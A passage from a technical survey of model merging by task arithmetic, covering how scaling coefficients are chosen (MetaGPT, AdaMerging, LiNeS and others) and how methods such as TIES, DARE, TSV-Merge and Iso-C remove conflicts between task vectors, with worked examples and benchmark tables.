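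The title still overstates the result. On a set of bird photographs, the CLIP model with the penalty finished at 47.7% using the fixed coefficient and 53.4% using the calculated one. On ImageNet-R split into 20 tasks, the figures were 66.5% and 70.7%. The advantage over P&M with its calculated coefficient also depends on the starting model. For the model in the table, that advantage averaged only half a point across seven combinations of dataset and number of tasks.

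### Swapping lengths while keeping directions

The penalty could make vectors safer by shortening them or by improving their direction. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues took a CLIP model that had learned four ImageNet-R tasks and trained two vectors for the fifth, identically except that only one used the penalty. They then rescaled each vector to the other's length and tried coefficients from 0 to 1.

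| Direction from | Length | Interference | Range of accuracy over all α (points) | Accuracy at α = 0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training without penalty | 11.72 (own) | 163 | 17.8 | 66.7 |
| Training without penalty | 1.56 (swapped) | 2.9 | 2.4 | 76.5 |
| Training with penalty | 1.56 (own) | 30 | 3.1 | 77.3 |
| Training with penalty | 11.72 (swapped) | 1,695 | 70.0 | 14.1 |

Shortening the unpenalised vector removed most of its sensitivity and nearly all of its disadvantage at α = 0.8. Lengthening the penalised vector ruined the model. At equal length, the direction learned under the penalty causes about ten times as much interference as the unpenalised one. The penalty works despite this because the penalised vector is so short.

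Part of this result arises because α is measured relative to the vector's length. Shortening a vector by a factor of 7.5 and adding it at α = 0.8 gives the same model as adding the original at α of about 0.11. The shortened vector looks insensitive to α because coefficients from 0 to 1 cover only about the first 13% of the original path. A wide plateau in α can therefore mean either that the loss changes slowly along the path or only that the vector is short.

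The original long vector reached about 77.5% accuracy at its best coefficient, 10.7 points higher than at α = 0.8. The penalised vector's best was also about 77.5%, so for this one task, a well-chosen coefficient would have done as well as the penalty. But finding that coefficient took test images from the earlier tasks, which a system that can't keep old data won't have. A vector that works at a fixed α = 0.8 doesn't require this search.

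Over a whole sequence of tasks, the penalty does more than rescale. On CLIP it raised average accuracy by 8.0 points even when P&M calculated its coefficients. Another test suggests that some of the gain doesn't depend on adding the vectors to the running model. Liu and colleagues trained every vector as usual but never added any. With the penalty, accuracy on the ImageNet-R tasks in the earlier table was still 84.5%, compared with 76.6% without the penalty and 86.4% when they did add the vectors.

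They conclude that much of the improvement is already in the vector before merging. But a discarded vector can't improve the final model, so any improvement in that case must come from the small classification layer that they train alongside each vector. A short vector changes the model's internal features only slightly, so a classifier trained with it still works when the vector is missing or scaled down. This part of the benefit wouldn't carry over to the usual CLIP tests of task arithmetic, which keep the classification layer frozen.

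A vector can also be too short for the model to learn the new task. Liu and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 0 to 1. Accuracy peaked between 0.003 and 0.01 and then fell, while the plateau kept widening and interference kept dropping. Plateau width is only a useful measure alongside accuracy, because a vector of length zero gives the same model at every coefficient, so its plateau width is a perfect 1 even though the model has learned nothing.

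### Distance and direction

Once the task vectors are fixed, a single λ only selects a point on one line through the base model. If λ is too small, the model gains too little of each skill, and if it is too large, the tasks interfere too much. If fine-tuning were a single gradient descent step, changing λ would be the same as changing the learning rate. Changing λ does not affect the ratio of interference to squared length, which differed tenfold between Liu and colleagues' two vectors.

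Separate coefficients change the mix of vectors and therefore the direction of their sum, but they can't change the direction of any one vector. In the three-weight example, the task vectors (0.4, −0.2, 0) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) cancel at the second weight. If the second task doesn't need its change there, the ideal edit is (0.5, −0.2, 0.3), which keeps everything both tasks need. Getting 0.3 at the third weight requires λ_2 = 1, and getting 0.5 at the first then requires λ_1 = 1, which brings back the cancellation, so no pair of coefficients gives the ideal edit. Reaching it requires changing individual entries of the second vector, or fine-tuning in a way that keeps the unnecessary change out of that vector.

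## How scaling coefficients are chosen

When labelled validation data is available, the simplest method is grid search. One builds a merged model for each of several values of λ, measures its average accuracy on held-out examples of every task, and keeps the best value. *AdaMerging* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a range of shared coefficients on the eight CLIP tasks with ViT-B/32. The best, λ = 0.3, gave an average accuracy of 69.1%, compared with 65.8% for plain averaging.

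Grid search quickly becomes impractical when each task has its own coefficient. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024) calculate in *MetaGPT* that searching three coefficients in steps of 0.01 takes a million passes through the data. Even a single λ can be slow to tune because, as De Jorge and colleagues point out, many vision models need a new output module trained for each candidate value, which can take hours or days.

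### Rules that use only the weights

MetaGPT is a formula that sets the coefficients from the lengths of the task vectors, with no data:

λ_t = ‖τ_t‖² / (‖τ_1‖² + … + ‖τ_T‖²)

Zhou and colleagues assume that outputs change linearly along each task vector and that the vectors are orthogonal. They then bound how much worse the merged model's loss on task t can be than the fine-tuned model's. The bound amounts to:

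(δ²/2) ‖τ_t‖² [(1 − λ_t)²‖τ_t‖² + Σ_{k≠t} λ_k²‖τ_k‖²]

The first term in the brackets accounts for the missing part of τ_t, and the sum accounts for the other vectors. The constant δ depends on the data, but it cancels if the largest δ is used for every task. Adding up the bounds and setting the derivative with respect to each λ_t to zero gives the formula.

The coefficients always add up to 1, and vectors of equal length all get 1/T, which is plain averaging. The CLIP vectors have similar lengths, so on the eight-task test the formula should score close to averaging's 65.8%, below a shared λ of 0.3. Zhou and colleagues designed it for large language models and warn that it may do badly on small ones. They merged a chat model, a maths model and a coding model, and averaged the scores on six benchmarks:

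| Base model | Plain averaging | Task arithmetic, one λ | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 30.6 | 30.1 | 31.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.8 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.6 | 45.0 | 45.2 |

MetaGPT scores between 0.1 and 0.9 points higher than the better of the two simple methods. On Llama-2-7B, most of the gain comes from school-level maths, where MetaGPT scored 45.4 and plain averaging scored 37.7. Both of MetaGPT's coding scores were about two points lower than with averaging. One would expect this pattern if the maths vector is the longest.

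Rescaling every vector to the length of the shortest has the opposite effect, because it shrinks long vectors the most. Which direction is right depends partly on how one counts losses. MetaGPT adds up absolute losses, so tasks with long vectors dominate the total. If we divide each task's bound by its value for the base model, the same calculation puts 1/‖τ‖² in place of ‖τ‖² throughout the formula. For one vector of length 3 and three of length 1, the rules give:

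| Rule | Long vector | Each short vector |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Same bound, relative losses | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Shrink to the shortest, then multiply by λ | λ/3 | λ |

MetaGPT's assumptions also don't fit its conclusion well. The proof assumes that the gradient of the outputs on task t points along τ_t. If the other task vectors are orthogonal to τ_t, adding them doesn't change those outputs, and the best coefficient is 1 for every task. Interference enters the formula only because the bound allows for the worst possible direction, so the coefficients it gives are heuristic rather than optimal.

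Shrinking also has little support. In the test by de Jorge and colleagues described earlier, it barely beat plain averaging and did worse than a single tuned λ.

### Minimising entropy on unlabelled inputs

AdaMerging learns the coefficients from unlabelled inputs by making the merged model more confident. It measures confidence by the entropy of the predicted class probabilities:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

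A model's output has an entropy of 2.3 if it gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, and 0.5 if it gives one class 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. Yang and colleagues found that entropy and loss had a rank correlation of 0.87 across the eight tasks, so lowering the entropy should usually lower the loss.

They start every coefficient at 0.3, run small batches of unlabelled test images from each task through the merged model, and compute the gradient of the total entropy with respect to the coefficients. They repeat this 500 times, updating only the coefficients. For comparison, they also train the coefficients with labels. The table gives average accuracies for ViT-B/32, in per cent.

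| Coefficients | Number | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared λ = 0.3 | 1 | 69.1 | – |
| One per task | 8 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| One per task and layer | 1,248 | 80.1 | 81.6 |

Joint training on all the tasks reaches 88.9%. The 1,248 coefficients for eight tasks come to 156 per task vector, so "layer" is used loosely here.

With one coefficient per task, the coefficients ranged from 0.14 for cars to 0.40 for traffic signs. Much of the effect was to trade accuracy on some tasks for accuracy on others: accuracy rose by 14.7 points on traffic signs but fell by 5.6 on textures and 4.9 on handwritten digits. Per-layer coefficients improved accuracy on all eight tasks, and on ViT-L/14 they raised the average from 84.5% to 90.8%.

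AdaMerging's objective doesn't penalise confident wrong answers, so greater confidence doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. When Yang and colleagues added impulse noise to the test images of four tasks, AdaMerging raised average accuracy from 56.1% to 62.8%, but lowered accuracy on satellite images from 49.1% to 30.8%.

Learning the per-layer coefficients took about two hours on one consumer GPU, and 50 minutes was enough to reach 77.1%. Memory is a bigger obstacle for large models, because the GPU has to hold the base model, all the task vectors and the intermediate results needed to compute gradients. *CABS+* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids gradients by using an evolutionary search for one coefficient per task. The search draws random sets of coefficients around a central guess, measures the loss of each merged model, and moves the guess towards the better half. On a Mistral model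 this needed less than a quarter of AdaMerging's GPU memory. *CABS+* also reports better overall performance than AdaMerging, but it prunes the vectors first, so the search may not be the cause.

Entropy also requires a model that chooses among classes. De Jorge and colleagues instead compare internal features, which works for any kind of task. For each task t, they measure how far the merged encoder's features are from those of the fine-tuned encoder:

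D_t(λ) = average over images x of ‖f(x; θ_new) − f(x; θ_t)‖

One method is to choose the single λ with the lowest average distance over all tasks, using 128 unlabelled training images per task. On sets of 8, 14 and 20 CLIP tasks, the resulting accuracy was within half a point of that from choosing λ with labelled validation data, for both ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14.

### Looking for consistent answers

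When a language model writes out solutions instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, one can ask it the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. *Decouple before Integration* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this agreement to combine two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate written solutions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets it attempt problems and rewards answers that a program verifies as correct. When both started from the same maths-oriented Qwen model, the SFT task vector was about 30 times as long as the RLVR one.

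One method searches for two coefficients between 0 and 2. Before merging, it prunes both task vectors and restores their original lengths. For each candidate pair of coefficients, the merged model answers 64 unlabelled questions several times each. The consistency score is the share of answers to a question that match the most common one, averaged over all the questions. Because a model can be consistently wrong or repeat the same nonsense, the method also requires low perplexity. It keeps the best pair after 100 trials, with earlier results guiding later ones.

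| Qwen2.5-Math-7B model | Average on six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SFT alone | 44.1 |
| RLVR alone | 45.5 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 48.2 |
| Merged, both coefficients 0.5 | 46.3 |
| Merged, both coefficients 1 | 47.8 |
| Merged, both coefficients 0.71 | 48.5 |
| Merged, coefficients from the search | 49.3 |

The search scored 0.8 points higher than the best shared coefficient, but this gain depended on how the questions were chosen. Yuan and colleagues had left out questions on which both models' answers were very unstable, and mixed easier and harder ones. With randomly chosen questions, the search scored only 48.0, so a fixed coefficient of 0.71 would have been better.

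The result is also a reason to be cautious about setting coefficients by vector length. MetaGPT's formula would give the RLVR vector a coefficient of about 0.001, which would nearly remove it. But adding both vectors at full strength, without pruning, gives 46.9, better than either model alone, so the short vector evidently contributes a lot at its original length.

The search took 20 GPU hours, compared with more than 1,000 for SFT followed by RLVR. The 20 hours exclude training the two fine-tuned models, so the comparison is fair only if someone has already published them.

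### Smaller coefficients for shallow layers

AdaMerging generally learned smaller coefficients for shallow layers, those nearest the input, than for deep ones. The usual explanation is that shallow layers detect general features that every task needs, while deep layers use those features to produce answers for a particular task. Changing a shallow layer can therefore hurt performance on every task while bringing little benefit to one.

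Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*, tested layer-dependent scaling with single task vectors on ViT-B/32. They kept the last layer's change at full strength and shrank the changes progressively towards the first layer. Accuracy on the fine-tuned task fell only from 90.5% to 90.3%, while average accuracy on the other seven tasks rose from 38.0% to 48.0%, close to the base model's 48.3%. Shrinking the changes to the deep layers instead lowered accuracy on the fine-tuned task much more. Most of the accuracy that CLIP loses on other tasks through fine-tuning therefore comes from changes to the shallow layers, which contribute little to the fine-tuned task.

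For merging, they use a coefficient that rises in a straight line from layer 1 to layer L:

λ^(ℓ) = α + β(ℓ − 1)/(L − 1)

They set α to 1/T when summing T vectors and tune only β on validation data, so the search takes no more compute than tuning a single λ. For example, with eight tasks, 12 layers and β = 0.44, the coefficient would rise by 0.04 per layer, from 0.125 to 0.565. The table compares this method with a single tuned λ, with results in per cent.

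| Model | Tasks | One λ | LiNeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 8 | 69.7 | 74.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | 20 | 60.3 | 63.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 8 | 84.0 | 86.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | 20 | 74.0 | 77.1 |
| T5-large | 7 (text) | 71.9 | 76.4 |

On eight tasks with ViT-B/32, tuning one number this way gained 4.5 points, more than twice what AdaMerging gained from using a separate coefficient for each task. Varying the coefficient with depth therefore mattered more on this test than varying it between tasks. Depth isn't a universal guide, however. In T5, which has an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that writes the answer, Wang and colleagues applied the rule only to the decoder.

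Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*, choose layers by what they changed, not by depth. Their base models had already learned to follow instructions, and further fine-tuning tends to reinforce this. Adding several task vectors can therefore strengthen it too much. They compute an instruction vector, the change that first taught the model to follow instructions, and compare it layer by layer with the total change up to the fine-tuned model. They then rank the layers by cosine similarity. The most similar layer gets rank 1 and the least similar gets rank L:

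λ^(i) = λ r_i / L

Layers that mostly reflect instruction training therefore get small coefficients. When Chen and colleagues merged maths and coding vectors into Gemma-2-9B at λ = 0.5, their method raised the maths score from 83.5% to 84.6% and the coding score from 64.6% to 65.9%, a gain of only two problems out of 164 in coding. Some or all of the gain may come from the smaller edit, because the ranks also cut the average coefficient roughly in half and they didn't compare their method with plain addition at λ = 0.25.

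### Coefficients for parts of layers

If a part of the network responds linearly to its task vectors, the best coefficients follow from a formula. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs*, found that whole Llama-2 models were far from linear between the base and fine-tuned weights, but that their individual layers, attention blocks and feed-forward blocks were close to it. For each module, they want the merged version to produce the same output as the fine-tuned version for task t when it receives inputs from task t. Write Δ_j(x) for the change that task vector j makes to the module's output on x. The coefficients that minimise the total squared error are:

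(α_1, …, α_T) = A⁻¹b, where A_jk = Σ_t E_t[Δ_j · Δ_k] and b_j = Σ_t E_t[Δ_j · Δ_t]

E_t is the average over inputs from task t. Suppose there are two tasks, and each vector's change has a mean squared size of 1 on its own task and 1/3 on the other. If the two changes are orthogonal, each diagonal entry of A is 4/3, each entry of b is 1, and both coefficients are 0.75. The simple loss model earlier gave the same answer, but here the interference is measured on the actual module.

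Dai and colleagues merged models for maths, coding and Chinese–English translation, using separate coefficients for attention and feed-forward blocks. The method needs 30 examples per task and no gradient steps. They compared it with task arithmetic using coefficients chosen by grid search.

| Tasks merged | 7B, grid search | 7B, formula | 13B, grid search | 13B, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, coding | 27.5 | 27.3 | 34.6 | 35.1 |
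| Maths, translation | 54.7 | 55.9 | 64.7 | 66.1 |
| Coding, translation | 51.1 | 49.8 | 53.2 | 52.5 |
| All three | 39.6 | 42.9 | 48.2 | 51.1 |

The formula improved the score by about three points with three tasks, but did worse than grid search on three of the six pairs. Dividing the model more finely doesn't always help either. When Dai and colleagues gave each attention head its own coefficients, the three-task score dropped to 8.2 on the smaller model and 22.6 on the larger, although single heads are also nearly linear. They suspect that the same head serves different purposes in different tasks, so no compromise between its fine-tuned versions works.

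Other methods learn a coefficient for each block of weights by gradient descent. aTLAS, from 2024, minimises the ordinary classification loss on a small labelled set. For block j, the edit is:

θ_new^(j) = θ0^(j) + λ_1^(j)τ_1^(j) + … + λ_T^(j)τ_T^(j)

With few examples, some of these coefficients will fit noise. *Variational Task Vector Composition* (2025) adds a gate that keeps only coefficients that appear reliable. The gate raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 86.0% in the paper's own method and improved aTLAS on every dataset.

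*CoMerge* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) learns the coefficients for language models from pairs of good and bad answers. For each prompt, the good answer comes from the specialised model and the bad one from a model merged by plain addition with λ = 0.4. The method adjusts the coefficients to make the good answer more likely relative to the bad one. It uses one coefficient per task for each of the 289 weight tensors merged in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so five tasks require 1,445 coefficients. The merged model reached an average normalised score of 0.997 and outperformed those produced by all the other merging methods tested.

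### Tuning on the test inputs

AdaMerging tunes its coefficients on the same test images that Yang and colleagues use to measure accuracy, though without the labels. The evidence suggests that the coefficients don't overfit those images. Tuning on 5% of them gave the same 80.1% accuracy as tuning on all of them. Tuning on 0.1% still gave 74.0%, almost five points above the result with the shared λ.

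The comparison is still unfair to methods that use only weights, because AdaMerging also uses unlabelled images from each task. Unlike a fixed λ, it can adapt if noise or a new camera changes the images. A fair test would give every method the same unlabelled images, separate from the test set, as De Jorge and colleagues do when they choose λ from training images. AdaMerging's advantage is available to a company that has unlabelled images from its users, but not to someone who has only downloaded the models.

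### Merging or training

Learning 1,248 coefficients from data by gradient descent is a very restricted form of training. Each ViT-B/32 task vector has about 113 million entries, and the coefficients can only scale blocks of them up or down or reverse their sign. This limits what the method can learn, and even with labels, AdaMerging stays more than seven points below joint training.

A shared λ is therefore too weak a baseline for these methods. They should also be compared with other ways of training on the same data that take little compute. Zheng and colleagues did this by also training all the merged model's weights on the same pairs of answers. Their 1,445 learned coefficients scored almost as well as full training and reached their best score in 60% fewer GPU-minutes. Learned coefficients still require training, so the main argument for them is that they need less compute.

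In *Escaping Optimization Stagnation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) learn coefficients over repeated rounds, using the movements from earlier rounds as new directions. They report that the merged model can outperform the separately fine-tuned models on average. They also use the method to fine-tune models for single tasks, so choosing coefficients this way differs little from fine-tuning.

### Reusing coefficients

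Tuned coefficients sometimes still help on data not used for tuning. Yuan and colleagues merged two stronger maths models using coefficients tuned on maths questions, then tested the merged model on science and general knowledge. It averaged 60.5, compared with 58.3 and 57.9 for the two original models. They didn't try a fixed coefficient there, so the gain may come from merging these two models rather than from the tuned coefficients.

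Yang and colleagues merged six of the eight CLIP vectors and tested the model on the other two tasks. Compared with a shared λ, AdaMerging raised accuracy on house numbers from 44.9% to 60.9%, but lowered it slightly on aerial scenes, from 52.3% to 50.2%. Accuracy on house numbers may have improved because the six vectors included the one for handwritten digits. It is unclear whether the experiment tests reuse of the learned coefficients, since Yang and colleagues describe adapting to unlabelled inputs from unseen tasks as one of the method's uses.

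Both experiments change the test data but keep the same task vectors. Reusing coefficients for a different set of vectors is riskier. The best shared λ varied from 0.10 to 0.40 between the sets in the previous section, and AdaMerging's per-task values varied almost threefold within one set. Using smaller coefficients for shallow layers seems to carry over better than any particular value. Doing so improved all the image and text merges in the LiNeS table, although Wang and colleagues tuned β again for each one.

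## Removing conflicts between task vectors before adding them

When two task vectors change the same weight in opposite directions, adjusting their coefficients to resolve the conflict also rescales everything else in the vectors, as the three-weight example showed. Several methods therefore modify the task vectors of already fine-tuned models before adding them.

### TIES

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) point out in *TIES-Merging* that task vectors can also interfere when they don't change a weight in opposite directions. Fine-tuning makes many small weight changes that have little effect on task performance. On eleven text tasks, keeping only the largest 20% of each task vector's entries worked about as well as keeping them all. But averaging the small entries with large ones shrinks the large ones. If one task needs a weight to change by 0.6 and two others have entries near zero for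 that weight, the average change is only about 0.2.

Their method, TIES, has three steps:

1. Trim each vector by keeping its largest entries, usually the top 20%, and setting the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign for each weight by adding up the remaining entries and taking the sign of the total.
3. Average the entries that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros and entries with the opposite sign.

One then multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the base weights. Here is the calculation for three vectors of four weights, keeping the two largest entries of each:

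| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ_1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| τ_2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| τ_3 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| τ_1, trimmed | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| τ_2, trimmed | 0.4 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| τ_3, trimmed | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | + | − | none |
| TIES | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.03 |

At weight 2, TIES keeps the full change that task 3 needs. At weight 3, tasks 1 and 3 need an increase, but TIES chooses the sign with the larger total, and task 2's decrease of 0.8 is larger than 0.5 + 0.2. TIES therefore lowers the weight by 0.8, which is worse for tasks 1 and 3 than plain averaging, which leaves it almost unchanged. At a disputed weight, TIES gives one side its full change instead of reconciling the tasks, and this helps only if the larger changes usually matter more.

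With λ tuned on validation data, TIES reached 73.6% on the eight CLIP tasks with ViT-B/32 and 86.0% with ViT-L/14, compared with 70.1% and 84.5% for plain addition. The election accounts for only part of such gains. When Yadav and colleagues removed one step at a time from a merge of T5-base models, the score fell by 1.5 points without trimming, 1.4 without the election and 1.9 when the average included the zeros. Fixing λ at 1 lowered the score by 2.5 points, more than any of these changes.

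Merging would work much better with more accurate signs. In a test on eleven text tasks, Yadav and colleagues replaced the elected signs with those of a jointly trained model, which raised the average score from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the joint model's own 73.1. Anyone who has the joint model doesn't need to merge, but the result suggests that the election often picks the wrong sign. Conflicts become more common as the number of models grows.

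### DARE

DARE, which Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, introduced, drops entries at random. It sets each entry δ of a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the surviving entries by 1 − p. The expected value of the new entry is the old one:

E[new entry] = p × 0 + (1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) = δ

With p = 0.9, for example, an entry of 0.4 has a 90% chance of becoming 0 and a 10% chance of becoming 4, so its expected value is still 0.4. A linear layer's output is a sum of weights times inputs, so its expected value doesn't change either.

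The actual output varies, but the random errors partly cancel when many weights contribute. If 4,096 weights contribute equally to the change in an output, the typical error is about 5% of that change at p = 0.9 and 16% at p = 0.99. This may explain why larger models tolerate a higher p. Yu and colleagues could usually drop 90% of a task vector with little loss in performance, and 99% in a model with 70 billion weights. DARE stops working when the changes to the weights are too large. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changed each weight by less than 0.002, but continued pre-training could exceed DARE's limit, with changes of around 0.03.

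The same calculation gives a reason to doubt that DARE removes conflicts. The expected sum of the thinned vectors is the sum of the original vectors, so opposite entries still cancel on average. At p = 0.9, two opposite entries both survive only 1% of the time, but an entry that survives alone is ten times its original size. In *CrossMean*'s tests of the eight tasks on five CLIP image encoders, DARE's accuracy was always within 0.3 points of plain addition's. However, Yu and colleagues report gains from DARE when merging language models.

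### Orthogonal directions for each task

TIES and DARE treat every weight separately, but a layer multiplies its inputs by a whole matrix. The part of task vector τ_t that belongs to one weight matrix is itself a matrix, Δ_t. Singular value decomposition (SVD) expresses Δ_t as a sum of terms σuvᵀ. Each term takes the input's component along a direction v and changes the output along a direction u, scaled by the singular value σ. The input directions are orthogonal to one another, as are the output directions. Keeping the k terms with the largest σ gives the closest rank-k approximation of Δ_t.

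A few of these terms produce most of a task's effect. *Task Singular Vectors* reports that keeping only 3% of them for each task lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points. Within one task the directions are orthogonal, but directions from different tasks can overlap. Suppose task 1's change responds to inputs along (1, 0) and task 2's to inputs along (0.6, 0.8). An input meant for task 1 then also triggers task 2's change, at 60% of its strength.

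The paper's merging method, TSV-Merge, reduces this overlap. It keeps 1/T of the directions for each of T tasks, places the tasks' output directions side by side in a matrix U, and replaces U with the nearest matrix whose columns are orthogonal. If the SVD of U is PDQᵀ, that matrix is PQᵀ. TSV-Merge does the same with the input directions, then rebuilds the merged matrix with the original strengths. In the example, the nearest orthogonal pair is (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). The input along (1, 0) now produces 95% of task 1's change and 32% of task 2's, so interference falls by about half while task 1's change is only slightly weaker.

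The two steps depend on each other, as these normalised accuracies for ViT-B/32 show:

| Method | 8 tasks (%) | 20 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 76.5 | 66.8 |
| Keeping 1/T of the directions | 75.2 | 66.3 |
| Making all directions orthogonal | 82.6 | 69.9 |
| Both | 92.3 | 84.3 |

A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 mutually orthogonal directions, so eight tasks can have at most 96 each. If each task has 768 directions instead, making them all orthogonal distorts them badly.

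### Evening out the strengths

Isotropic merging, from *No Task Left Behind*, addresses an imbalance in the sum. Where several tasks have similar directions, their changes add up, so a few terms dominate the summed matrix. For each task, the paper measured how much of Δ_t lies within the sum's main directions. Tasks with a larger share tended to keep more of their possible gain (correlation 0.88). The digit and traffic-sign tasks, which overlap, did well. The car, texture and scene tasks had less in common with the others and did poorly.

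The basic version, Iso-C, computes the SVD of the summed matrix and replaces all the singular values with their mean. Singular values of 9, 2 and 1 would all become 4. This weakens the directions that many tasks share and strengthens the rest. Moving the singular values gradually to the mean improved performance on every task.

Making directions equally strong doesn't help a task whose directions are missing from the sum. A second version, Iso-CTS, therefore keeps the strongest 80% of the summed directions and replaces the rest with directions specific to each task. In a 768-by-768 matrix with 20 tasks, each task gets seven or eight directions. Iso-CTS scored 2.8 points higher than Iso-C on 20 tasks with ViT-B/16, but about the same on eight tasks.

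### Methods from 2026

*DC-Merge* evens out the strengths of the directions within each task matrix before merging, instead of in the sum afterwards. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues argue that skill at a task depends mainly on the directions of the weight change, not on their relative strengths. When they gave all directions in a LoRA task vector the same strength, CLIP kept at least 95% of its fine-tuned accuracy on seven of the eight tasks and 87% on the eighth. Randomly disturbing the directions reduced performance much more.

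DC-Merge then builds one set of orthogonal input and output directions for all tasks and rewrites each task matrix in those coordinates. It merges the rewritten matrices by plain addition or TIES. Before converting the result back, it deletes the entries that connect one task's input directions to another task's output directions. Without this deletion, normalised accuracy on 20 tasks with ViT-B/32 drops from 88.2% to 77.6%.

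Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging in the Essential Subspace*, question using SVD to choose which directions to keep. SVD ranks directions by their strength in the weights, but their effect on the output also depends on the inputs. A direction of strength 1 that receives inputs of size 10 changes the output by 10, twice as much as a direction of strength 5 that receives inputs of size 1, yet SVD would drop the first direction before the second. Li and colleagues instead run 32 unlabelled examples per task through each fine-tuned model and keep the directions in which each layer's outputs change most.

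Li and colleagues also multiply parts of the update by the square of their relative size, so that large changes count for more. Their method differs from isotropic merging mainly in where it evens out the strengths of the changes. Within each layer, making the directions orthogonal also makes their strengths equal, as in Iso-C, but the method then scales up whole layers with large changes.

*GRAM* (2026) and *PACT* (2026) build on the same ideas. *GRAM* sorts tasks into groups, separating those whose directions differ most. *PACT* is an add-on meant to protect the core of each task vector, and reports improvements to plain addition, TSV-Merge and Iso-C for every CLIP size and number of tasks tested.

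### The methods on the same image tasks

The figures below are average accuracies, in per cent. Those for the base model and Iso-C come from *No Task Left Behind*, and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues. The two papers report matching results for the methods they share. Consensus TA adds the task vectors as usual but leaves out the weights that matter to fewer than two tasks.

| Method | ViT-B/32, 8 tasks | ViT-B/32, 20 tasks | ViT-L/14, 8 tasks | ViT-L/14, 20 tasks |
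|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.3 | 56.1 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| Simple averaging | 66.3 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 71.6 |
| Plain addition | 70.8 | 60.5 | 84.9 | 74.0 |
| TIES | 75.1 | 63.4 | 86.9 | 75.7 |
| Consensus TA | 75.0 | 65.4 | 86.3 | 79.0 |
| TSV-Merge | 85.9 | 77.1 | 93.0 | 87.7 |
| Iso-C | 86.3 | 75.5 | 94.2 | 87.6 |
| Iso-CTS | 86.2 | 78.1 | 94.7 | 90.1 |
| DC-Merge | 87.1 | 80.6 | 94.3 | 90.5 |
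| Separate fine-tuned models | 92.8 | 91.4 | 95.8 | 94.7 |

Treating the weights as matrices, as TSV-Merge does, brings the largest improvement. On eight tasks with ViT-B/32, TSV-Merge gains 15 points over plain addition, while TIES gains about four. With ViT-L/14, one merged model comes within about a point of eight separate models. Merging 20 tasks with ViT-B/32 is harder, and DC-Merge achieves 69% of the possible gain over the base model.

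Plain addition is probably slightly better than it looks here. On ViT-B/32 it does worse than simple averaging, which shouldn't happen with a well-tuned λ, because with 20 tasks λ = 0.05 gives simple averaging. The finer search by de Jorge and colleagues reached 62.6%, still far below the matrix methods.

The order of the matrix methods is much less certain. *GRAM* reports 88.7% for its own method on eight tasks with ViT-B/32, 85.8% for Iso-CTS and 85.0% for TSV-Merge. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) reports 82.9% and 83.0% for the same two methods. Reruns of one method thus differ by as much as most methods differ from each other. *CrossMean*, which used different fine-tuned models, reports only 62.6% for Iso-C, below plain addition. An implementation difference may explain this, but someone who applies Iso-C to their own models can't count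 on getting 86%.

All these figures are for full fine-tuning. Merging LoRA models is much harder. On eight tasks with ViT-B/32, Zhang and colleagues got 52.8% with plain addition and 64.2% with DC-Merge, compared with 87.8% for the separate LoRA models. They suggest that a LoRA vector has few important directions, so disturbing any of them harms the merged model.

Plain addition, TIES, Iso-C and Iso-CTS still need a tuned λ, and so does DARE when combined with plain addition. For users without validation data, TIES has a fixed recipe that keeps the top 20% and sets λ = 1. On CLIP, this recipe scored 72.4% with ViT-B/32 and 86.0% with ViT-L/14, almost as good as with tuning, but on T5-base it scored four points lower than with tuning. TSV-Merge works well with λ = 1, which scored within one point of the best λ on all 17 combinations of a CLIP model and eight tasks. DC-Merge uses the λ from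 plain addition or TIES.

*Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) describes a method with no λ. Its only setting is a rank, fixed at 16 for every model. The researchers chose that rank using the same eight tasks they report results on, so those results don't fully test whether the method works without tuning.

### One linear system per layer

In *CrossMean*, Moshe Eliasof shows that many merging formulas have the same form. For each layer, they solve:

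Wᵀ = (A_1 + … + A_T)⁻¹ (B_1W_1ᵀ + … + B_TW_Tᵀ)

W_t is the layer's weight matrix in the model fine-tuned on task t, and W is the merged matrix. The matrices A_t and B_t determine how much each model contributes to W. For plain addition and TIES, the same formula applies to the changes Δ_t instead of the full weights.

| Method | A_t | B_t |
|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | identity | same as A_t |
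| Plain addition | identity | λ times A_t |
| TIES | mask of the entries that count | λ times A_t |
| Fisher merging | Fisher information for each weight | same as A_t |
| RegMean | X_tᵀX_t | same as A_t |

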